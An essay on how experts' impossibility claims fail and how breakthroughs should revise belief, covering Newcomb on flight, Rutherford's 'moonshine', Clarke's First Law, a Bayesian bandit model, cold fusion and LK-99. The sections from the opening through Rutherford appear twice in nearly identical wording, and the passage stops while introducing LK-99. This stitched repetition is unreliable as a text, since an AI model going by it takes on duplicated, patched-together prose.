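# How breakthroughs change what is thought possible: technological spillover and the revision of expectations

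## Feasibility assumptions and how they fail

A feasibility assumption is a shared belief that nobody can do something, or do it at an acceptable cost, on which people base plans or further results. Around 1900, most scientists believed that heavier-than-air flying machines were infeasible. The inventor Hiram Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments in aeronautics, people did not generally believe that a large machine of this kind would ever lift itself off the ground under its own power.

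The American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave the belief its best-known defence. He first argued the case in "Is the Airship Coming?" (*McClure's Magazine*, 1901), and did so again in "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", an article in the weekly *The Independent* that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. In the second article, most of which also appears in his essay collection *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He thought this was about as well demonstrated as a physical fact can be. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the *Independent* article.

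Newcomb called a piece of reasoning a demonstration. The word is more useful if reserved for a public result that others can check and that shows someone has done what was in question. The Wrights' flights became a demonstration in this sense once others could check them.

Spillover is the work by others that a breakthrough makes possible or worth attempting, in the same field or another. Airlines are spillover from flight because they need aeroplanes. People also used flight as an argument for attempting things that had little to do with aeroplanes. In the mid-1930s P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on space travel and asked readers to remember how impossible flying had once seemed. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley, reviewing it for *Nature*, called the analogy misleading and the scheme essentially impracticable. The science-fiction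 writer Arthur C. Clarke tells this story in a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints. Woolley was wrong about space travel, but he had a point about the analogy, since the success of aeroplanes is no evidence about rockets.

### Four kinds of limit

A claim that something is impossible may rest on a law of physics, the state of engineering, cost, or an unproven mathematical conjecture. Different evidence would overturn each kind of claim.

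Perpetual motion is the standard example of a limit set by physical law. The machine would have to deliver energy without drawing on any source, which the conservation of energy rules out. Only an experiment in which conservation failed could show it to be possible. But an argument from a correct law can still reach a wrong conclusion, because it also assumes that the law covers the case. In the companion chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke imagines telling a physicist of about 1890 that two lumps of uranium 235, brought together suddenly, will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. The physicist would have answered that energy has to come from a definite source, such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a coiled spring, and that none of these could supply it. The physicist would have been right about the conservation of energy, which the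 atomic bomb obeys, but wrong to treat the list of known sources as complete.

Engineering limits are easier to overcome. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of a mechanical computer in the first half of the nineteenth century but never finished one. Clarke blames the machining of the day, which could not produce cogs and gears to the standard Babbage needed. A biographer writing a dozen years after Babbage's death expected the engine to remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Better tools or a different route to the same end can overcome a limit like this, and Babbage's ideas eventually benefited from both. Electronic computers arrived in the 1940s, and the Science Museum in London now has a working version of his simpler calculator, the Difference Engine.

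Some feasibility assumptions concern cost. A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William H. Pickering allowed that a machine might cross the Atlantic with one or two passengers, but he thought the trip would be too expensive for anyone who could not afford a private yacht. Disproving that claim required affordable fares rather than a single successful crossing, and prices usually come down over years, through the work of many people.

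The firmest impossibilities are those proved in mathematics. Newcomb liked to compare flight with squaring the circle. Mathematicians had proved that the classical methods cannot square the circle, so no later ingenuity will help. Many working limits in computer science have no such proof. One was the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm for a standard family of logic puzzles needs a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A refutation in October 2026 overturned it completely and at once, as any valid disproof of a conjecture does.

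### Newcomb's argument, premise by premise

Newcomb's case against the flying machine rested mainly on how weight and wing area change with size. Doubling every dimension of a machine increases its weight eightfold, because weight is proportional to volume, but increases its wing area only fourfold. He illustrated this with a toy that could fit in a watch-case and fly around a room carrying a button.

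Suppose the toy weighs *w* and carries a load *b*. A copy *n* times as long, wide and thick weighs *n*³*w*. If each square inch of wing holds up as much as before, the wings support a total of *n*²(*w* + *b*), and what remains for cargo is

*n*²(*w* + *b*) − *n*³*w*,

which falls to zero when *n* = 1 + *b*/*w*. So a toy that could carry its own weight in buttons would, at twice the size, only just hold itself up. In 1901 Newcomb concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

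The geometry is right, but the condition about each square inch of wing need not hold. The lift on a wing grows with the square of its speed through the air, so an enlarged copy can make up the deficit by flying √*n* times faster, or about 41 per cent faster for a machine of twice the size. Newcomb himself explains earlier in the same essay that, for any tilt of the wing, one can calculate a speed at which it will bear any required weight. The law of the cube and the square therefore means that a larger machine needs more speed and engine power, but it does not by itself rule out a machine that can carry a man.

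Newcomb also assumed that the large machine would have the same design as the small one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could multiply small lifting surfaces instead of enlarging one. Newcomb called this "quite true" and restricted his law to machines built "on the same model throughout". His result was then sound, but it applied only to enlarged copies of toys, which nobody was proposing to fly in. In the 1901 article he also argued from materials, calling for a metal so stiff that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would behave like a board, yet weigh no more than a ton. No such metal existed, but a builder can get stiffness from a braced frame and cover it with cloth.

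Newcomb also saw landing as a problem. In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he pictured the owner of an aeroplane travelling at several hundred feet per second and asked how he was ever going to stop. Newcomb reasoned that speed alone held the man up, so he would fall once he slowed down. But that speed applies to a very small wing, like the plane ten feet square in Newcomb's example, and larger wings fly more slowly. Pickering, writing after real aeroplanes had been built, put the speed of a 30-horsepower machine at 40 miles an hour, or about 59 feet per second. A pilot also doesn't have to stop before reaching the ground. The engineer Octave Chanute, whose gliding trials are described in *Chanute Experiments*, insisted on full-sized machines with a person riding in them, and his account treats landing as a routine part of the flight that called for larger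 movements than the rest.

Newcomb could have known most of this, since his own essay included both the relation between speed and lift and Bell's objection. But in October 1903 he could not have learned from published work whether an engine could be made light enough, or whether a pilot could control a powered machine. Maxim had built a machine that rose from its rails but, as far as Newcomb knew, had never followed it up, and Newcomb could fairly count that as evidence against powered flight. These were good reasons for doubt, but they fell far short of the near-proof he claimed.

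### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist when he reviewed a quarter of a century's work on the transmutation of atoms for the British Association at Leicester on 11 September 1933. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), records his warning to people who hoped to get power from such transmutations that their expectations were "the merest moonshine".

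*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, gives a fuller wording, in which Rutherford limited his judgment to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Newspapers were less careful. Two days after the talk, the Otago Daily Times article *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried a cable under the words "A theory exploded". According to the cable, experiments had shown the hopes to be moonshine; it left out the qualification about present means and knowledge.

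Rutherford compared the energy put in with the energy released. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in his laboratory at Cambridge, had split lithium nuclei by firing accelerated protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (the electron volt is a small unit of energy used in physics). But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, according to a lecture Rutherford gave in January 1936. With protons of one million electron volts each, an experimenter would have to put in a hundred million million electron volts to get 17 million back, a return of roughly one part in six million.

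Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship". At that voltage, breaking even would have taken one hit in seventeen shots. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford on this ground, and compares power from proton beams with making antimatter at the CERN laboratory to fuel an engine. Other eminent physicists agreed with Rutherford at the time, including I. I. Rabi of Columbia University. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Einstein thought the effort fruitless, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to recede as knowledge advanced.

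All the numbers in the account were sound, but the conclusion "moonshine" also depended on a false premise, that the experimenter has to supply the energy for every projectile. If a neutron splits a nucleus and the split releases two more neutrons, those can split two more nuclei without further energy from the experimenter. Soon the energy spent on the first neutron hardly matters. Uranium turned out to behave this way. Neutrons can enter nuclei more easily than protons can because they carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

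Physicists thought of such a chain reaction soon after Rutherford spoke. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist and refugee, recalled in *England 1933* (1967) that the idea occurred to him that autumn as he walked through London, pondering Rutherford's remark. In 1934, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau told a questioner that if somebody found a neutron-induced reaction that released further neutrons, "one is all set".

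Nobody knew of a substance that could sustain a nuclear chain reaction when Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein analyses the patent on the blog Nuclear Secrecy. In its main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, which depends on a double neutron that no one had detected. Szilard also proposed that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but by Wellerstein's calculation that reaction absorbs energy. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the patent. By the end of 1938 Szilard had reached much the same view. His reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe how experiments on indium, his last candidate, failed. An editor's note gives 21 December 1938 as the date of his letter asking the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann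 found barium where they had expected radium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first recognised sign of fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

Badash and colleagues note, however, that physicists already knew nuclear masses well enough to see that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, but find no sign that anyone speculated about it. By the mid-1930s, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was bombarding uranium with neutrons and thought it might be making new, heavier elements. Someone could perhaps have recognised fission a few years early. But those experiments had not begun in September 1933, so I don't think Rutherford could have checked the premise.

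## Feasibility assumptions and how they fail

A feasibility assumption is a shared belief that nobody can do a certain thing, or do it at an acceptable cost, and people base plans or further results on it. Around 1900, most scientists made this assumption about heavier-than-air flying machines. The inventor Hiram Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments in aeronautics, people did not generally believe that a large machine of this kind would ever lift off the ground under its own power.

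The American astronomer Simon Newcomb gave the best-known defence of this belief. He first argued for it in "Is the Airship Coming?", a 1901 article in *McClure's Magazine*, and then in "The Outlook for the Flying Machine", an article in the weekly *The Independent* that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. The second article, which makes up most of a chapter in his essay collection *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, claimed that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Newcomb thought this was about as well demonstrated as a physical fact can be. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, eight weeks after the *Independent* article.

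Newcomb used the word "demonstration" for a piece of reasoning. The word is more useful if it means a public result that others can check and that shows someone has done what was in question. The Wrights' flights met this definition once other people could check them.

Spillover is the work by others that a breakthrough makes possible or worth attempting, in the same field or another. Airlines are spillover from flight because they need aeroplanes. People also used flight as an argument for attempting things that have little to do with aeroplanes. In the mid-1930s P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, published a book on space travel and asked readers to remember how impossible flying had once seemed. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley, reviewing it for *Nature*, called the analogy misleading and the scheme essentially impracticable. The science-fiction writer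 Arthur C. Clarke tells this story in a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). Woolley was wrong about space travel, but he had a point about the analogy, since a working aeroplane is no evidence about rockets.

### Four kinds of limit

A claim that something is impossible may rest on a law of physics, the state of engineering, cost, or an unproven mathematical conjecture. The distinction matters because different evidence overturns each kind of claim.

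The standard example of a physical limit is perpetual motion. The machine would have to deliver energy without drawing on any source, which conservation of energy rules out. Only an experiment in which conservation failed would make it possible again to argue for such a machine. But an argument based on a correct law can still be wrong, because it also assumes that the law covers the case at hand. In a companion chapter, which Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints, Clarke imagines telling a physicist of about 1890 that two lumps of uranium 235 will release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal if someone brings them together suddenly. The physicist would have answered that energy has to come from a definite source, such as a chemical reaction, a battery or a coiled spring, and that none of these could supply it. The atomic bomb is consistent with conservation of energy,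 but it uses a source that was missing from the physicist's list.

Engineering limits are less firm, because better tools or a different method can overcome them. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of a mechanical computer in the first half of the nineteenth century but never finished one. Clarke blames contemporary machining, which could not produce cogs and gears to the standard Babbage needed. A biographer writing a dozen years after Babbage's death expected the engine to remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Babbage's ideas eventually benefited from both a different method and better tools. Electronic computers arrived in the 1940s, and the Science Museum in London now has a working version of his simpler calculator, the Difference Engine.

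Some feasibility assumptions concern cost. Clarke quotes the astronomer William H. Pickering, writing a few years after the first aeroplanes flew. Pickering accepted that a machine might carry one or two passengers across the Atlantic, but he thought the trip would be too expensive for anyone who could not afford a private yacht. A single successful crossing would not have disproved his claim about cost. That required affordable tickets, and prices usually fall over years, through the work of many people.

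Mathematics has the firmest impossibilities of all, but some of its limits look firm without having been proved. Newcomb liked to compare flight with squaring the circle. Mathematicians had proved that the classical methods cannot square the circle, so no later ingenuity will help. Many working limits in computer science are unproven conjectures, which a single valid disproof would overturn completely and at once. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time any algorithm needs to solve a standard family of logic puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. It was refuted in October 2026.

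### Newcomb's argument, premise by premise

Newcomb's main argument against the flying machine was that weight grows faster than wing area as a machine gets larger. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight, because weight is proportional to volume, but multiplies the wing area by only four. He illustrated this with a toy that could fit in a watch-case and fly around a room carrying a button.

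Suppose the toy weighs *w* and carries a load *b*. A copy *n* times as long, wide and thick weighs *n*³*w*. If each square inch of wing holds up as much as before, the wings support a total of *n*²(*w* + *b*), and what remains for cargo is

*n*²(*w* + *b*) − *n*³*w*,

which falls to zero when *n* = 1 + *b*/*w*. So a toy that could carry its own weight in buttons would, at twice the size, only just hold itself up. In 1901 Newcomb concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

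The geometry is right, but the condition about each square inch of wing is flawed. The lift on a wing grows with the square of its speed through the air, so an enlarged copy can make up the deficit by flying √*n* times faster, or about 41 per cent faster for a machine of twice the size. Newcomb himself explains earlier in the same essay that for any tilt of the wing one can calculate a speed at which it will bear any required weight. The law of the cube and the square therefore means that a larger machine needs more speed and engine power, but it does not by itself make a man-carrying machine impossible.

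Newcomb also assumed that the large machine would have the same design as the small one. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could multiply small lifting surfaces instead of enlarging one. Newcomb called this "quite true" and restricted his law to machines "on the same model throughout". The restricted law was sound, but it covered only enlarged copies of toys, and nobody was proposing to fly in those. He also argued from materials, calling in the 1901 article for a metal so stiff that a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would behave like a board, yet weigh no more than a ton. No such metal existed, but a builder can get stiffness from a braced frame and cover it with cloth.

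Newcomb also doubted that an aeroplane could land safely. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reproduces, he pictured the owner of an aeroplane travelling at several hundred feet per second and asked how he would ever stop, since only speed held him up and he would fall once he slowed down. That speed applies to a very small wing, like the ten-foot-square plane in Newcomb's example. Larger wings can fly more slowly. Pickering, writing after aeroplanes had been built, put the speed of a 30-horsepower machine at 40 miles an hour, or about 59 feet per second. A pilot also doesn't have to stop before reaching the ground. The engineer Octave Chanute, whose gliding trials *Chanute Experiments* describes, insisted on testing full-sized machines with a person aboard, and he described landing as an ordinary part of the flight that required larger movements than the rest.

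Newcomb could have known most of this. His own essay included the relation between speed and lift, as well as Bell's objection. But in October 1903 he could not have looked up whether an engine would be light enough, or whether a pilot could keep a powered machine under control. He could also fairly count it as evidence that Maxim had built a machine that rose from its rails and, as far as Newcomb knew, had never followed it up. These were good grounds for doubt, but they were far weaker than the near-proof he claimed.

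### Rutherford's moonshine

Ernest Rutherford was the world's leading nuclear physicist when, on 11 September 1933, he reviewed a quarter-century of work on the transmutation of atoms for the British Association at Leicester. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), records his warning to people who hoped to get power from such transmutations that their expectations were "the merest moonshine".

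*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery of fission, gives a fuller wording of Rutherford's judgment, which limits it to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". Newspapers were less careful. Two days after the talk, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in the Otago Daily Times, carried a cable under the words "A theory exploded". The cable reported that experiments had shown the hopes to be moonshine, and did not mention present means or knowledge.

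Rutherford compared the energy needed to split nuclei with the energy released. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, working in his laboratory at Cambridge, had fired accelerated protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts of energy, but Rutherford said in a lecture in January 1936 that only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. With protons of one million electron volts each, an experimenter would therefore put in a hundred million million electron volts to get 17 million back, a return of roughly one part in six million.

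Ernest Lawrence, who was working on the same problem at Berkeley, called it "purely a matter of marksmanship". At that voltage, breaking even would have taken one hit in every seventeen shots. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford on this ground, and compares power from proton beams with making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine. Other eminent physicists agreed with Rutherford at the time, including I. I. Rabi of Columbia University. A newspaper reported in 1934 that Einstein thought the effort fruitless, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed to recede as knowledge advanced.

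All the numbers in the account were sound, but the conclusion "moonshine" also relied on the false assumption that the experimenter must supply the energy for every projectile. Suppose a neutron splits a nucleus and the split releases two more neutrons. Those can split two more nuclei without any further energy from the experimenter, and soon the energy used for the first shot hardly matters. Uranium turned out to behave this way. Neutrons suit the purpose because they carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them as they repel protons.

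Physicists were considering such a chain reaction almost as soon as Rutherford had spoken. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London, recalled in *England 1933* (1967) that the idea occurred to him that autumn as he walked the streets thinking about Rutherford's remark. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau told a questioner in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

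Nobody knew of a substance that would do it, but Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 anyway. Its main example, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on the blog Nuclear Secrecy, has carbon and beryllium passing neutrons back and forth, and depends on a double neutron that no one had detected. Szilard also proposed that beryllium might turn one neutron into two, but by Wellerstein's calculation that reaction absorbs energy. Wellerstein thinks a reader in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the whole proposal. By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up on it too. His reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration* describe failed experiments on indium, the last element he tried, and an editor's note dates his letter asking the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent to 21 December 1938. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, where they had expected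 radium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. This was the first recognised sign of fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his withdrawal by telegram.

Someone could perhaps have recognised fission a few years early. Badash and colleagues note that physicists already knew the masses of nuclei well enough to see that splitting a heavy one would release energy, but find no sign that anyone speculated about it. By the mid-1930s, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was bombarding uranium with neutrons and seemed to be making new, heavier elements. In September 1933, however, those experiments had not begun, and Rutherford had no way of checking the premise his conclusion depended on.

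### Nerve and imagination

Clarke named these mistakes in two chapters, both titled "Hazards of Prophecy". In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see that they point to an inescapable conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster uses the known facts correctly, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that it might exist. The philosopher Auguste Comte made the second mistake when he wrote in 1835 that we could never learn what the heavenly bodies are made of. He could not have foreseen the spectroscope, which astronomers use to identify the elements in a star from its light.

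Clarke classes Newcomb's error as a failure of nerve and Rutherford's as a failure of imagination. Their premises support this division, though his wording needs some correction. "Nerve" suggests cowardice, a word Clarke also uses, but by his own account Newcomb wrote about aerodynamics without understanding it, which is a failure to do the reading. A. W. Bickerton, a professor who dismissed the idea of shooting at the moon in 1926, made the same mistake. He calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine holds fewer than 1,500. Both figures are reasonable, but the fuel does not have to escape with the payload, because a rocket burns most of it near the Earth. Here too the arithmetic was correct, and the existing literature would have exposed the bad premise.

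Clarke is a little unjust to Rutherford when he says that Rutherford failed to consider that someone might discover a reaction yielding more energy than it takes to start. In the 1936 lecture, as Badash and colleagues quote it, Rutherford said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity using little energy. Fission would later supply something close to this. Around 1930 he had also suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence.

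The distinction is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. A forecaster can guard against a failure of nerve by reading what specialists have published and checking each premise against it, but reading cannot reveal a fact that nobody has discovered. A forecaster can still say which discovery would change the answer, as Rutherford and Landau did. Newcomb did so too but chose badly, asking for either a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some unsuspected force to exploit it, or a way of reversing gravity.

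### Counting the failures

Clarke concluded from his cases that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". This rule is now called Clarke's First Law. The cases cannot support it, because Clarke chose them because the scientists had been wrong. Twenty such errors would give an error rate of 50 per cent if scientists had made forty claims of impossibility, but 0.05 per cent if they had made forty thousand.

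The sample is also skewed because people remember wrong impossibility claims better than right ones. People write about a claim when it is proved wrong, but no event prompts them to write about one that still holds, such as the claim that perpetual motion or faster-than-light travel is impossible. Newcomb's verdict became a stock example within a few years, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opens with it. Hardly anyone quotes the other impossibility claims in the same essays, including two that have held up. Newcomb ridiculed a scheme, paid for by Congress, to bring down rain over Texas by bombarding the sky with dynamite. He also warned against trying to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, since no known substance would withstand the pressure.

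People with something to sell can use this lopsided record. *Historical Perspective*, a page on a website about a supposed perpetual-motion wheel, retells the story of Newcomb and the flying machine, presumably so that readers will doubt the experts on the wheel as well. Newcomb had answered this kind of argument in 1901. He wrote that the many wonders we have seen do not show that nothing is impossible, least of all when people have long sought a particular wonder and never found it. People had long sought flight too, and it proved possible, but his point is still a sound reply to such anecdotes.

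People also remember hopeful predictions selectively. The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* observes that someone who makes an unlikely forecast that comes true gets a reputation as a seer. The chemist Frederick Soddy looks prescient today because he was convinced, decades before fission was discovered, that people would harness atomic energy. Few remember the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton, who wondered in 1900 whether disks of radium would soon light bicycles.

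Clarke wrote in 1962 that he did not know whether anyone had looked into why "they" said it couldn't be done. To measure how often experts are wrong about impossibility, a researcher would have to collect every such claim in a set of journals over some period, regardless of how each turned out, sort the claims by the kind of limit behind them, and find out how sure each expert was. Early in 1939, when fission was already known, Fermi told Rabi and Szilard that there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction in uranium. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn ran an experiment at Columbia and, in one afternoon, saw the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. If experts commonly mean about ten per cent by "remote", then about one in ten of the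 things they call remote should happen, and a list of the ones that did is not evidence that the experts were wrong.

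## How far a reported breakthrough should change belief

Fermi's estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction in uranium could rise or fall with evidence. The standard model of how far such an estimate should move comes from the economics of research and exploration. Keller, Rady and Cripps gave the model its best-known form in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), and *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes the literature on it as now quite large.

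Keller and colleagues use "bandit" to mean a slot machine with two arms. The safe arm pays a known amount, while the risky arm may pay well or may never pay. Their examples are oil companies deciding how much to spend on an untouched site and health authorities deciding how many patients should get a new drug. Researchers deciding whether to keep trying something their colleagues think impossible face much the same choice.

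### Belief after failure

In the model a project is either feasible or not. An infeasible project never succeeds. A feasible one succeeds at random at a rate λ, which means that in any short stretch of work *dt* it has a chance λ*dt* of succeeding, and that the average wait is 1/λ. Let *p* be the probability that observers give to the project's being feasible. Failure is certain if the project is infeasible and slightly less than certain if it is feasible, so each stretch without success lowers *p* a little. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the drop as λ*p*(1 − *p*)*dt*. Adding up these drops over *t* years, from a starting belief *p*₀, gives

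*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ exp(−λ*t*) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(−λ*t*)).

The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that the project is feasible divided by the probability that it is not. Each run of *t* years of failure multiplies the odds by exp(−λ*t*). A single success raises the probability of feasibility to 1, because an infeasible project cannot succeed.

The *t* in the formula counts years of work, not calendar years. Ten groups working for two years count as much as one group working for twenty, and years in which nobody tries do not count. So someone who argues that a thing must be impossible because nobody has done it in a century needs to know how many people tried.

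Keller and colleagues also work out when a group should give up. Suppose that safe work brings in 1 a year, that a feasible project would bring in 5 a year on average, that λ is 0.1, and that the group discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. By their formula, a group working alone should carry on until its belief that the project is feasible falls to about 0.077, which takes about 25 years from even odds. Ten groups that shared their costs and benefits should carry on until 0.012. But if the ten decide separately, each would rather wait for the others' results than run its own project. In the equilibrium where all ten behave alike, they quit at 0.077, the same point as a group working alone.

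Once everyone has quit, no new evidence comes in and beliefs stop changing. With these numbers, people who reason correctly still abandon one feasible project in twelve. An assumption about feasibility can therefore be reasonable but wrong, and it can stay wrong as long as nobody has a reason to try again.

### Belief after a report

Belief should jump to 1 only after an unmistakable success. Most people hear of a breakthrough as a claim, and laboratories sometimes claim to have done something impossible. *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, a 2010 sequel by Keller and Rady, models a risky arm that pays out at either a high or a low rate, so one payout no longer proves that the arm is good. Each payout multiplies the odds that it is good by the ratio of the high rate to the low rate. Players keep experimenting at beliefs where a lone player would stop, because a success may lead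 others to experiment too, and their results are useful while it is still uncertain whether the arm is good.

The same rule applies to reports. If a report is ten times more likely when the thing is feasible than when it is not, it multiplies the odds of feasibility by ten. The change in the odds depends only on this ratio. Even if a room-temperature superconductor is possible, a given laboratory is very unlikely to announce one this year. An announcement would still be strong evidence if laboratories hardly ever announced one in error.

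The example in the table is a project with a starting belief of 0.5 that it is feasible and a λ of 0.1 a year, so a feasible version would take ten years on average. One group works on it for 20 years and fails. Then a report of success appears, which is ten times as likely if the project is feasible as if it is not. A second report follows, equally strong and independent of the first. The last column gives the chance that a related project is feasible, assuming that chance is 0.6 if the first project is feasible and 0.05 if it is not.

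| Stage | Odds | Belief in the first project | Chance of the related project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After 20 years of failure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| After one report | 1.35 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| After a second, independent report | 13.5 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| After a certain success | – | 1.00 | 0.60 |

After the first report, the claim is only slightly more likely than not to be true, because years of failure had already lowered the odds to about seven to one against. Yet that report accounts for about half of the total rise in the related project's probability, from 0.12 to 0.60. People in a neighbouring field may therefore have good reason to start work before anyone has confirmed the report. Even certainty about the first project would raise the second's probability no higher than 0.60, because the second has difficulties of its own.

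The effect on the related project depends entirely on the gap between 0.6 and 0.05. If the two numbers were equal, success in the first project would make no difference to the second. When Woolley objected to the argument from aeroplanes to spaceships, he was in effect treating them as close.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains the heavier hydrogen isotope deuterium, using an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. Most of the time the cell gave off as much energy as it took in and stayed at about 30 °C. In some runs the temperature then rose suddenly to about 50 °C, with no change in the power supplied, and stayed there for two days or more. Fleischmann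 and Pons believed no chemical reaction could account for the heat.

Physicists had good reason to doubt the claim from the start. The fusion they knew takes place at millions of degrees, and each watt of heat from ordinary deuterium fusion comes with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. The two chemists reported only small amounts of neutrons. Anyone who accepted their claim had to believe both that fusion could happen in a glass cell and that it was a new kind of fusion, which released almost all its energy as heat. But high-temperature superconductors had come as a surprise three years earlier and had turned out to be real, which made scientists more willing to listen.

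Apparent confirmations of cold fusion came within three weeks of the first announcement. On 10 April a group at Texas A&M University published results showing excess heat, and later that day the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that it had detected neutrons. If each report was ten times more likely if the effect was real than if it was not, the two together would have raised a belief of 0.01 to about 0.5. Georgia Tech withdrew its announcement three days later, after finding that its detectors gave false readings when they got warm. Robert Huggins at Stanford also had an early positive result, which was the only scientific support for the claim at hearings in Congress on 26 April. When he presented his data, the excess was one degree Celsius, which chemical differences between heavy and ordinary water could explain.

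Most other attempts failed. Nathan Lewis and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tried many variations of the experiment without success, and Douglas Morrison, a physicist at CERN, said that essentially all the attempts in Western Europe had failed. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May, 39 days after the press conference, eight of the nine leading speakers said they considered the claim dead, and the ninth abstained. In November a panel of the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy and advised against special funding.

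Publications on cold fusion peaked the year after most scientists had stopped believing the claim. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 246 in 1989, 320 in 1990 and 177 in 1991, followed by a long decline to 20 in 2001. These figures measure attention better than belief, because they include refutations and journals take months to publish papers.

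A failed repetition is stronger evidence against an effect the more often the effect would appear if it were real. If a real effect would appear in nine careful attempts out of ten, and a false one would never appear, one failure divides the odds that the effect is real by ten. If a real effect would appear in only one attempt out of ten, it takes 22 failures to reduce the odds by about as much. Fleischmann and Pons had published few details, and the heat came and went even in their own cells, so a supporter could always blame a failure on the palladium or on a lack of patience. Such excuses lower the assumed success rate, which makes each failure weaker evidence, and people can go on believing the claim for a long time.

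Supporters could also cite positive results. In September 1990 the National Cold Fusion Institute, which the state of Utah had founded with $4.5 million, listed 92 groups in ten countries that had reported supporting evidence. The list left out every group that had looked and found nothing, and groups using similar cells and similar methods of measuring heat could easily make the same mistakes. Putting the reports into the model as if they were independent would therefore overstate the evidence. Even if each report were only 10 per cent more likely with fusion than without it, 92 of them would multiply the odds by more than 6,000, making cold fusion almost certain. The institute itself found no excess heat and closed in June 1991, when its money ran out.

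The Department of Energy held a second review in 2004. Its reviewers split about evenly over whether the experiments had produced excess heat, but most said the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in over a decade of work. Researchers who are learning to control a real effect usually make it larger or more regular, so the lack of progress was evidence against the claim.

### LK-99

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance and expels magnetic fields, but every confirmed example needs extreme cold, high pressure or both. On 22 July 2023 a team led by Sukbae Lee and Ji-Hoon Kim, at a start-up in Seoul, posted two papers about a compound of copper, lead, phosphorus and oxygen that they called LK-99. In one of them, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) claimed that LK-99 superconducts in ordinary conditions, and the team put its upper temperature limit at about 127 °C or higher.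 Their evidence included a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet and a tenfold drop in electrical resistivity at 104.8 °C. The recipe needed no high-pressure equipment, so other laboratories could try it at once.

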